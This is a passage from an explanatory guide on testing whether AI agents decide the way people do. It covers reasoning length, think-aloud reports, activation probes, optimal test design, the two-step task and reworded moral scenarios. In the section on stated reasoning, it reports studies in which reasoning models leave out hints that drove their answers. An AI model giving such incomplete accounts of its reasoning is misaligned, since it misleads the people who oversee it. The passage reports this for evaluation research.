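Making every choice harder doesn't help tell the two shoppers apart, because their accuracy falls by the same amount. Their decision times differ fourfold however hard the choices are. We could also detect Tom from his decision times, because he takes no longer when two products are nearly equal in value.

People partly control how long they think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million games and found that players spent longer on positions where further thought was more beneficial. The relationship was stronger among better players. A long response time can therefore mean that the problem is hard, that the person is careful, or that they expect more thought to help.

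### Reasoning length

A model's running time depends on its hardware, so researchers count the tokens it writes before answering. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared these token counts with people's response times. In the published version, DeepSeek-R1 and human volunteers solved seven kinds of problem. Within each kind, the model tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that response times and token counts were both lowest for arithmetic and highest for puzzles about transforming colored grids.

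The first figure means that reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times across problems. The second is striking but is based on only seven averages. Both concern *difficulty profiles*, meaning which problems take more time or reasoning, and two different procedures can share a profile. Suppose the store lists two, four, six or eight attributes for each product. When the number of attributes doubles, Ruth and her sister both read twice as many values. If each value takes the same time, their times correlate perfectly, even though they read the values in a different order and do different calculations.

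De Varda and colleagues accept this. When a critic compared the match to the resemblance between a bird and a car, they replied that they were claiming an empirical similarity in what problems demand, not a shared algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found the same kind of match in decisions about moderating online content and includes a similar caution.

The length of the question can produce part of the correlation between people's response times and a model's reasoning length. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people short stories with a missing middle and asked which of two explanations fitted better. People's times correlated with item length at 0.67. If a model's reasoning length correlated with item length at, say, 0.6, then people's times and the model's reasoning length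 would correlate at 0.67 × 0.6, or 0.40, even if they had nothing else in common.

After Arthur statistically removed the effect of length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which had no training in long reasoning and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to, still reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so most of the match may not depend on reasoning training. Averaging over 25 runs at a setting that varies the output raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, which suggests that a single run is a noisy measure of how much work a problem takes.

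A stronger test would change the effort and observe the effect. In the threshold account, lowering the threshold *a* makes people faster and less accurate. Some reasoning models have an effort setting that might work the same way. Vankov and colleagues, who are among the critics, found that changing this setting in GPT-OSS-120B had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning even for trivial problems such as 2 + 2, and suspected that the model had simply learned to be wordy.

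Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the manipulation with two sizes of the model and found that the correlation with human times hardly changed. They read this as a sign that the match is a stable result of training. But the setting also had little effect on the length of the reasoning, especially in arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect the correlation to change. The setting does matter in other tasks, such as the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, where extended reasoning greatly improved models' final answers.

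Hu and Wang's better evidence comes from arithmetic problems that differ in one respect, such as whether the sum needs a carry. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern in how much it wrote. Wordiness alone would not explain this. Hu and Wang also cite a study of smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. The smaller models' reasoning looked much like the larger model's, but its correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger model.

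The same feature of a choice can also have opposite effects on people's effort and a model's reasoning length. A default option is supposed to save people effort, yet *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro used about three times as many reasoning tokens when a default was present, possibly because it was evaluating the default. A model that answers in a single token has no reasoning length to measure, and the computation behind that token does not grow with the difficulty of the choice.

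### Stated reasoning

People can also think aloud, saying what they are thinking as they decide. Verbal reports can be useful, as they were when the children Siegler studied explained how they had solved each sum. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used think-aloud reports to guide an automated search for decision strategies.

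In the study, 72 people talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote candidate programs for each person, both from the choices alone and from the choices plus the transcript. The researchers ran each search ten times, scored every program on ten held-out choices, and kept the best program. Adding the transcript lowered (improved) the best program's BIC for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

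The researchers then sorted the winning programs by structure. One class transforms and combines the payoffs and probabilities of each gamble before comparing the two. A second computes a utility for each gamble and works with the difference, U_A − U_B. A third applies if-then rules. For 69.4% of participants, adding the transcript moved the winning program into a different class, most commonly from the second to the first.

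That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the class would change if the researchers repeated the search on the same choices. With so few choices per person, which program comes first may be due to chance. Programs in different classes can also make identical predictions, since a softmax rule applied to two utilities gives the same probabilities as a logistic rule applied to their difference. In such cases the transcript is the only evidence for one class over the other, and the better BIC can't confirm that class is right. The improvement in prediction is therefore the firmer result. It shows that people's words contained information about their later choices that the search had not found in their earlier ones.

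Reasoning models produce a transcript without being asked. Unlike a person, the model reads its transcript as it writes, so the text can be part of the process as well as a record of it. To find out whether an answer depends on the text, researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Claude models.

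Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out what drove the answer. The usual test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that favors one answer, and checks whether the model mentions the hint when its answer follows it. In one study of 445 logic puzzles, discussed in *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator who tried only harmful hints would have concluded that its reasoning was almost complete. In another study, which tested only one kind of hint, reasoning models mentioned hints much more often than other language models did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between what open models write while thinking and what they write in the answer, so an evaluator should save both.

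The same test works for a shopping agent. Suppose it buys the premium product in 50 of 100 runs when that product is listed second and in 80 of 100 when it is listed first. Position then accounts for at least 30 of the 80 purchases. If position appears in the agent's reasoning for only 4 of those 80, we can infer that at least 26 of the other 76 depended on position, without knowing which ones.

People also leave things out, and a person who always takes the top item may sincerely say they chose by quality. But familiar phrases can make a model's text seem more revealing than it is. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that a "hmm" or an "aha!" in a model's reasoning need not serve the purpose it serves for people. An evaluator can still use such text to suggest strategies, as Xie and colleagues did with transcripts, and then test whether those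 strategies predict new choices. Misleading reasoning wastes time by suggesting wrong strategies, but the test will usually rule them out.

### Internal activations

Researchers can record a person's brain activity during a decision. In a model with downloadable weights, they can also change an activation and run the same decision again. This lets them distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse: that a quantity can be read from the activations, and that the choice depends on it.

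Imagine a small network that shops the way Tom does. One of its units holds the difference in value between the two products. Another holds 1 if the premium product is first on the list and 0 if not, and the network's choice copies this second unit. In the store that sorts by value for money, a probe trained on the first unit still predicts every choice, because value and position always agree there, so someone who relied on the probe alone would wrongly conclude that the network weighs value. An experimenter can find the mistake by changing each unit in turn, since the choice flips when they flip the second unit but stays the same when they set the first to a different number.

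The activation probes of Guiomar and colleagues were evidence of the first kind. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They grouped the internal features of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, into 270 clusters according to the tasks that activate them, and described what each cluster seems to do. The descriptions predicted which new texts would activate a cluster. Suppressing the clusters linked to a particular capability lowered the probability of correct answers on the relevant tasks more than suppressing unrelated clusters did.

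That second comparison is essential because damaging almost any part of a network can make its answers worse. An intervention can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behavior may be weak evidence of how it usually decides. It is safer to copy in activations from another real trial, such as one with the prices reversed.

The same team used the clusters to look for signs of particular strategies inside language models that were simulating people's choices. They then used what they found to revise standard decision models, and the revised models predicted held-out choices better. This is a good way to find new candidate strategies, but it doesn't show that the language model's own choices depend on those signs.

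An older case shows how little correct answers can reveal about the method behind them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned to add on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Earlier work had found that some networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm.

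Networks with a similar structure often used another method, the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies toward 7. For 0 and 2, which have the same sum on this circle, it lies toward 1, directly opposite. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 is on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the answer from the line, as if it had cut the circle into slices.

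The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock method lacks. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, which lies on every line and therefore doesn't identify the sum. The networks often get around this by running several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other. Someone who saw only the final answers would have no reason to suspect any of this, though a record of the network's confidence on pairs like 10 and 4 might have given a clue.

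Whether these are two procedures depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, each part of the calculation narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers. If one part narrows it to 2, 5, 8 or 11 and another to 2, 6 or 10, only 2 remains. Described this way, the two kinds of network do the same thing, although they differ at the next level of detail. A claim that a model and a person use the same procedure therefore has to specify which steps must match.

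Most evidence about people's brain activity during decisions comes from measuring it, because researchers can rarely alter a precise part of it and repeat the decision. Sun, Lu and colleagues report that activity in their clusters helps predict the brain's responses to language, but they are careful not to claim that the two systems are biologically equivalent.

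## Design a test on which the remaining explanations disagree

After fitting strategies and collecting process data, an evaluator may still have two or three explanations that fit all the evidence. The evaluator then needs a *separating test*, on which the remaining explanations predict different choices. Often this will also be an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses situations unlike those in the agent's training or in its first comparison with people.

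### Choose the test by calculation

The steps below are adapted from *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024).

1. List every explanation that still fits, each as an equation or program that gives choice probabilities. Include dull ones, such as random choice.
2. Simulate each explanation on many possible tests, using the whole range of parameter values that fit the earlier data.
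3. Pick the test that should reveal the most about which explanation is true, allowing for cost. Then run a model recovery check on the whole experiment.
4. Write down what each explanation predicts, how many trials there will be, and which results would contradict every explanation on the list.
5. Give the same test to people and to the agent.

The fourth step rules out the after-the-fact adjustments that make Anderson's mimicry argument so strong. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes software that carries out this step. Language models, each arguing for one theory, propose experiments, and the system picks the most informative one and records the predictions before any results arrive.

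For the third step, researchers usually calculate the expected information gain. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls this the most popular criterion for telling models apart and refers to a 1967 paper by the statisticians Box and Hill. Prystawski and colleagues use it to choose what their participants see, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

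EIG(d) = H(M) − Σ P(r | d) × H(M | r, d)

Here d is a possible test, r is a possible result, and M is the true explanation, which the evaluator doesn't know. The sum runs over all possible results.

- H(M) is the evaluator's uncertainty before the test. It equals −Σ P(m) ln P(m), where P(m) is the current probability of explanation m. It is 0 when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely.
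- P(r | d) is the chance of result r, averaged over the explanations in proportion to their current probabilities.
- H(M | r, d) is the uncertainty that would remain after result r.

So the gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the test.

Suppose an unknown shopper decides either as Ruth does, by weighing price against quality, or as Tom does, by buying whatever comes first on the list. The evaluator thinks the two equally likely, so the uncertainty about which rule the shopper follows is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logs). The evaluator sees only which product the shopper buys, not the order of the list.

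Now the store raises the price of the premium product so far that Ruth's rule predicts a purchase on only 10% of trials. The list order stays the same, so Tom's rule still predicts 60%. The chance of a premium purchase is the average of the two, 35%. If the shopper buys premium, the probability of Tom's rule rises to 0.30 / 0.35, or 86%, and 0.410 nats of uncertainty remain. If the shopper buys standard, the probability of Ruth's rule rises to 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%, and 0.617 nats remain. The expected gain from one purchase is

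0.693 − (0.35 × 0.410 + 0.65 × 0.617) = 0.148

The same calculation ranks other tests:

| Test | Premium purchases, Ruth's rule | Premium purchases, Tom's rule | Expected gain from one purchase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original store | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Higher premium price | 10% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Premium always listed last | 60% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Higher premium price, premium always listed first | 10% | 100% | 0.53 |

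The last test separates the rules best because its two changes push the predictions in opposite directions. In practice, each rule should allow for occasional mistakes. Otherwise a single standard purchase in that test would rule out Tom's rule for good, even if the shopper had clicked the wrong button.

### How many trials it takes

To plan the number of trials, it helps to work with odds. Each purchase multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the logs of these ratios add up. With the higher price alone, the expected evidence per trial is

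0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.55 nats if the shopper follows Ruth's rule

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) = 0.75 nats if the shopper follows Tom's

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0 nats. On average, about six trials are enough if Ruth's rule is true and four if Tom's is. In the original store, each purchase has the same probability under both rules, so each ratio is 1, its log is 0, and more trials there would not change the odds.

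Six trials is only an average. A shopper who follows Ruth's rule has only a 53% chance of buying standard all six times, which would bring the odds to 130 to 1. One premium purchase among the six lowers the odds to about 10 to 1. With 15 trials, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favor of the true rule about 95% of the time, whichever rule that is.

Experts don't necessarily find good tests by intuition. *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) compared computed designs for a simple economic game with designs that experts chose. According to *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, the experts' design cost more and was less informative. A simple learning rule best explained people's choices in the game, and equilibrium play did not describe them adequately.

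### If every explanation on the list is wrong

The formula assumes that one of the listed explanations is true. Suppose a confused shopper picks at random, buying premium half the time. In the store with the higher price, that rate is much closer to Tom's 60% than to Ruth's 10%. After about six trials, the odds would typically be 20 to 1 in favor of Tom's rule, even though the shopper never used it.

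A wrong parameter can do the same harm. Ruth's 10% is a forecast based on how she responded to smaller price differences. If the true figure is 25%, the evidence still favors her rule, but it takes about 19 trials instead of six to reach 20 to 1. Above 31%, the evidence counts against it. A shopper who cut her premium purchases from 60% to 35% because of the price would be classified as ignoring prices. This is why the second step uses a range of parameter values, and it is also a reason to report the shopper's actual rate along with the odds.

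Two separate tests, each of which changes only one explanation's prediction, can be safer than one combined test. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes a method of this kind from perception research, called maximum differentiation. It searches for a pair of stimuli that makes one model's responses differ as much as possible while the other model's responses stay the same, then swaps the models' roles. In the store, raising the price changes only Ruth's prediction, and reordering the list changes only Tom's. An agent that weighs price but also favors the top of the page would respond to both changes, and separate tests would make this obvious. In the combined test, its price sensitivity and position bias would partly cancel out.

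In a simulation by Jagadish and colleagues, such a test showed that the list of explanations was incomplete. A simulated person chose between two products on the advice of several experts, weighting each expert's approval by that expert's reliability. The researchers' automated system started with two other explanations: the person follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product, or just counts approvals. It designed choices for which the two explanations made different predictions. The simulated answers fell between the predictions, somewhat nearer to counting. The system inferred that both the number of experts and their reliability mattered, and proposed the weighted rule.

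The system needed 20 rounds instead of five to match simulated people who used less conventional strategies, either relying on a single expert or going against the majority. In the run with real people, it used ten experiments with 25 participants each. The mean squared error of its best theory's predicted choice shares fell from 0.093 after the first round to 0.0097 after the fifth.

An experimenter can also choose each trial based on the answers so far. This usually takes fewer trials, but Valentin and colleagues warn that participants may notice and change their behavior, and that an incomplete list of explanations may be especially harmful. *Knowing what to know* examines another problem, which is that the choice of starting probabilities affects which trials are picked. For comparing an agent with people, a fixed set of trials has the further advantage that both face the same ones.

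### What to change

The most useful change depends on which explanations remain. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal is acting out of habit or to reach a goal. In the version that Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and another lever for pellets of a second flavor. The experimenter then makes one flavor unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the animal returns to the levers, it will avoid the one for the unpleasant flavor if it presses to get a particular pellet, but will treat both levers alike if it presses out of habit.

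The levers deliver no pellets during the test, so the animal can't learn anything new from them. Because there are two levers, a general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both and would not look like a preference. Under some conditions, animals stop responding to the devaluation after long training.

A shopping agent could face a similar test. Suppose it has ordered almond milk and orange juice every week for a year, and the user mentions that a guest with a nut allergy is moving in. If no one has complained about an order yet, the next one shows whether the agent is repeating its past orders or acting on the reasons for them.

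Changing rewards and changing routes can separate agents that all pass as planners. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes both changes with sequences of images, but they can also be illustrated with a house. A red door leads to the library and then the garden, which holds $10. A blue door leads to the kitchen and then the cellar, which holds $1. After learning this, the player starts a few times from the library and the kitchen, without using the doors, and finds one of two changes. Either the garden and the cellar have swapped prizes, or the library now leads to the cellar and the kitchen to the garden. In both cases, the blue door is now the better choice.

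| What the player stores | Choice after prizes swap | Choice after routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| What each door has paid | Red | Red |
| Where each door ends up, and what each place pays | Blue | Red |
| Every step of each route, and what each place pays | Blue | Blue |

The player who stores where each door ends up is using a *successor representation*. This takes less computation than planning every step, but it goes out of date when the routes change. If a test changed only the prizes, this player would look like a full planner. When Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested both kinds of change in 2017, people adapted better to new rewards than to new routes, which suggests that they rely partly on stored predictions of this kind.

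In a game, the evaluator can change the opponent's incentives and leave the agent's own payoffs alone. Foster's matching pennies experiment had this feature, because raising Row's special prize left every one of Column's payoffs the same. If the prize goes from two to eight times the base, explanations of how Column decides make different predictions:

- A Column player who looks only at their own payoffs has no reason to change.
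- An equilibrium player cuts their share of Left from 50% to 12.5%.
- A player who expects Row to chase the big prize always plays Right.
- A player who learns only from Row's moves changes after Row does, so the first few rounds look like those of a player who ignores Row's payoffs.

An average over the whole game would make the last case hard to distinguish from the others, so the evaluator should plan to analyze the first rounds separately.

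An evaluator can also remove a cue that has matched the right answer, such as list position in the store that sorts by value for money. Reversing the cue has a larger effect than scrambling it. Suppose an agent picks the top product on 40% of trials and the better of two products on the other 60%. In the sorted store, it is right every time. With a random order, it is right on 80% of trials, because the top product is the better one half the time. With the worse product always on top, it is right on only 60%. The evaluator can instead keep the cue and remove the information that the task requires. If the store hides every price and quality rating, Ruth can only guess, and an agent that still finds the better product must be using something else.

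### The two-step task

The two-step task, the game with rockets and aliens that Centaur played, shows that a test can separate the explanations its designers had in mind and still mislead. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave it to 17 people for 201 trials each, with Tibetan characters in place of rockets. Each first choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time, and the chances of a payoff after the second choice drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

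The researchers wanted to separate two strategies. A *model-free* player repeats first choices that ended in a reward. A *model-based* player plans using its knowledge of where each rocket usually goes. The two differ most clearly after an unusual trip. Suppose rocket A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and rocket B flies to the purple planet 70% of the time. On this trip, rocket A flies to the purple planet instead, and the player finds treasure there. The model-free player picks rocket A again. For the model-based player, the treasure raises the value of the purple planet, say from 0.5 to 0.75, while the red planet stays at 0.5. Rocket A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.575, and rocket B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.675, so the model-based player switches to B.

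| Last trip | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, reward | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Usual planet, no reward | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual planet, reward | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Unusual planet, no reward | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

The supposed sign of planning is therefore an interaction, in which the effect of a reward reverses after an unusual trip. Daw and colleagues found both this interaction and a tendency to repeat rewarded choices. The tendency to repeat was clear in 14 of the 17 people, the interaction in 10, and both in 7. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on the model-free strategy and 39% on planning. The task became a standard test of planning, and Kwon and colleagues used it for their program search.

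Akam and colleagues simulated other strategies and found that some can produce the signature without planning. One was an ordinary model-free learner that took no account of which planet it had reached. Its choices still showed the interaction in a simplified version of the task, where 80% of trips went to the usual planet, and one planet gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%.

The learner's choices look like planning because of what it already believed before each trip, although the kind of trip had no effect on what it learned. The better rocket is the one that usually flies to the planet with the 80% payoff. After choosing it, the learner has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of an unusual trip with no reward. After choosing the worse rocket, the chance is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). An unusual trip with no reward is therefore a sign that the learner picked the better rocket, probably because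 it already valued that rocket highly, so it is likely to pick the same rocket again. For unusual trips with a reward, the percentages are reversed.

This false signature disappeared when the analysis included a term for whether the last choice was the better one. The effect was too weak to matter in the original task, but researchers had simplified the task to make good choices more rewarding, and this sensible change made the effect strong enough to mislead. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* likewise examines how changes in the task affect each strategy's predictions. An evaluator who alters a standard test should simulate all the explanations on the new version rather than assume that the old signature still applies.

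Two other strategies can imitate planning even with that correction. One uses the last reward as a cue, with a fixed rule such as "after treasure on the purple planet, take rocket B." This rule depends on nothing before the last trip, so checking whether earlier trips affect choices reveals it. The other strategy keeps a running estimate of which planet is the good one and always takes the same rocket for a given planet. Its choices looked very similar to a planner's. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but real players complete only about 200 trials.

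Total earnings don't distinguish planners from model-free learners either. In the original task, the best model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the best planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random play. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning earns no more in this task. Players therefore have little reason to plan, even though the task is meant to detect planning.

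Akam and colleagues doubt that fixed rules that imitate planning explain most of the human results, because people hear how the task works in advance and don't play long enough to discover such rules. They worry more about animals, which train for much longer. An AI agent may be more like the animals. Centaur's training included many people's records of this task, so it could have been following a fixed rule in the runs where it seemed to plan ahead.

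One remedy is to reverse the routes occasionally, so the rocket that usually went to the red planet now usually goes to the purple one. A planner can learn the new routes and keep planning, but a rule such as "treasure on purple, so rocket B" stops working. Akam and colleagues suggested this change, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that used it.

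### Misunderstandings that look like habits

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a player who plans with a false idea of the game can look partly model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated pure planners with muddled beliefs. One kind believed that a particular first choice was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 after usual trips and 0.2 after unusual ones. The standard analysis classified both as mixtures of planning and habit.

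The second kind shows why. If both planets start at a value of 0.5, a reward after a usual trip raises the planet's value to 0.9 and makes the rocket just used worth 0.16 more than the other one. A reward after an unusual trip raises the planet's value only to 0.6 and makes the rocket just used worth 0.04 less than the other. With equal learning rates, these two effects would be the same size and cancel out. Here they leave an average gain of 0.06 for the rocket that led to a reward, which looks in the analysis like a habit of repeating rewarded choices.

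Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea by accident. In a later blog post, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they had set out to study habits and found effects of reward that fitted neither strategy. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. So they rewrote the instructions as a story, with a physical reason for each unusual trip, and tested 45 people on two versions of it. These were the median weights on planning:

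| Experiment | Weight on planning |
|---|---|
| Original study by Daw and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Larger replication with 206 people | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet story | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 0.79 |

The odds and payoffs were the same as in the original study, so better instructions seem to have roughly doubled the apparent amount of planning. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) conclude in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people given detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence.

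That conclusion is probably too strong. A later preregistered experiment gave 59 people the magic carpet story and found a mixture again, even after excluding those who failed questions about the rules. But an unknown part of the original 61% may reflect confusion rather than habit. People can also know how a task is laid out without using that knowledge to plan their choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs of this knowledge in people's mouse movements, although their choices didn't reflect it.

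Suppose an evaluator gives people the original instructions and an AI agent a clear written account of the rules, and finds that the agent's weight on planning is twice as high as people's. The experiments by Feher da Silva and Hare suggest that the difference in instructions could produce the whole gap, so the result wouldn't show that people rely on habit and the agent doesn't.

### How far to go from the original situations

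A bigger change usually separates the explanations faster, but it also gives an agent more chances to misunderstand and takes each explanation further beyond the data that support it. For example, a small price rise might lower Ruth's predicted rate from 60% to 40% instead of 10%. Each trial would then give only 0.08 nats of evidence, and it would take about 37 trials instead of six to reach odds of 20 to 1. That is a lot to ask of a person but easy to run with an AI agent. When trials are easy to run, the smallest change that separates the explanations within the budget is usually the best place to start.

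How extreme a test can be depends on the claim being tested. If a firm only wants to know whether an agent will shop like its customers when prices rise by up to 20%, the agent's failure in a test with a 200% rise shouldn't count against it. A claim that the agent uses the same procedure as people has no such limit, but the test should still stay within situations that people can handle, because outside them people give the agent nothing to match.

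Making the change in steps also helps. If the price rises by 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, Ruth's rule predicts a gradual fall in premium purchases, and Tom's predicts none. An agent that follows Ruth's curve for three steps and then jumps back to 60% premium purchases fits neither rule. It may have decided, as some people would, that such a high price must be a typing error. A single test at the highest price would have made this agent look just like Tom.

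Several checks can help tell confusion from a different way of deciding:

- Ask the agent and the people about the rules, such as which rocket usually flies to the red planet. With a language model, ask in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect its choices.
- Include a control version with just as much new wording but no change that matters to any of the explanations, such as new product names. If the agent's choices shift there too, the unfamiliar wording may be the cause.
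- Look at the pattern of the failure. A rival explanation predicts particular choices, whereas confusion often produces scattered ones. But confusion can also be systematic, as it was for the simulated players who believed in an unlucky choice.
- Rewrite the instructions and run the test again. If the difference between the agent and people disappears, it came from how one of them understood the task.

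If an agent fails the questions about the rules, its choices in the test are little evidence of how it decides. If it answers them correctly, handles the control version and still chooses as a rival explanation predicted in advance, that is good evidence for the rival. For someone deciding whether to deploy the agent, though, confusion may matter as much as a different decision process. A shopping agent that misreads an unusual price list will still buy the wrong things. Distinguishing the two causes mainly helps the developer decide whether to rewrite the instructions or change the agent.

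## What altered tasks have shown about language models

Several groups of researchers have taken a model whose answers matched people's, changed the task and checked whether its answers still matched. Some changed a single word in a question, and others removed almost everything the model had to read. The match usually weakened, but that result alone doesn't show why. Such an experiment is most useful when it is a separating test and people take it too.

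### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, a research team reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did well because the wording of such scenarios is common in training text. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, which left the text almost the same but altered its meaning. Then 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. Here are some of the average ratings:

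| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win → running on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

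GPT-4o-mini rated running the marathon course as slightly worse than cheating on it.

The models' ratings of the original scenarios correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, but this is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. People's averages fell into two tight groups, with 16 good deeds near 3 and 14 bad ones near −2.7. A crude rater who gave every good deed 3 and every bad deed −3 would correlate with people at 0.99. If that rater then ignored the rewording completely, the correlation on the reworded scenarios would be 0.52. The table compares this imaginary rater with the real ones:

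| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rater | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

On the reworded scenarios, the two GPT models agreed with people about as well as the crude rater did. Llama and Centaur did a little better, but with only 30 scenarios that could be luck. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on millions of human choices, and its results were so close to Llama's that this training seems to have had almost no effect here.

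Noise in the human ratings can't explain the fall in agreement, because nearly 190 people rated each version and the standard error of an average rating is about 0.16 points. People also rated the changed scenarios, so the experiment shows directly that these models responded less to the changes than people did.

The cause is less certain. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalize to similar text rather than similar meaning. But the models may have treated the odd wording as a mistake and answered the question as it would normally be worded, despite a warning in the prompt that surprising words were not errors. The prompt also included example ratings, which might have encouraged extreme answers. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well detect the changes. An evaluator can easily check this using the 30 pairs and human ratings, all of which Schröder and colleagues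 published.

### Treats and everyday purchases

Sun and colleagues left the products and prices alone and changed the shopper's reason for buying. They were testing whether language models fit a theory of human choice that Shleifer, one of the team, had developed with other economists. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is. If jam is a treat, the shopper pays more attention to quality, and if it is a staple, to price. The value of a product to the shopper is

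u = α_Q × q − α_P × p

where q is quality, p is price, and α_Q and α_P are the weights the shopper gives them. The theory predicts that a cue of pleasure raises α_Q relative to α_P.

More purchases of the fancy jam would not be enough to confirm this. Suppose one jam costs $4 and has a quality score of 50, and another costs $8 and scores 70. A shopper who sees jam as a staple gives quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 6. The fancy jam gains 20 points for quality and loses 24 for price, so it ends up 4 points behind. A cue of pleasure could put it 4 points ahead by changing the weights to 1.2 and 5. It could also do so by adding a bonus of 8 points to whichever product is fancier, with the weights unchanged. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to vary the price and the quality:

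| | Lead of the fancy jam | If it costs $1 more | If its quality is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical cue | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| Pleasure cue, new weights | 4 | −1 | 16 |
| Pleasure cue, fixed bonus | 4 | −2 | 14 |

With new weights, the extra dollar lowers the fancy jam's score by 5 points instead of 6, and the extra quality raises it by 12 instead of 10. With the fixed bonus, the shopper responds to price and quality exactly as before.

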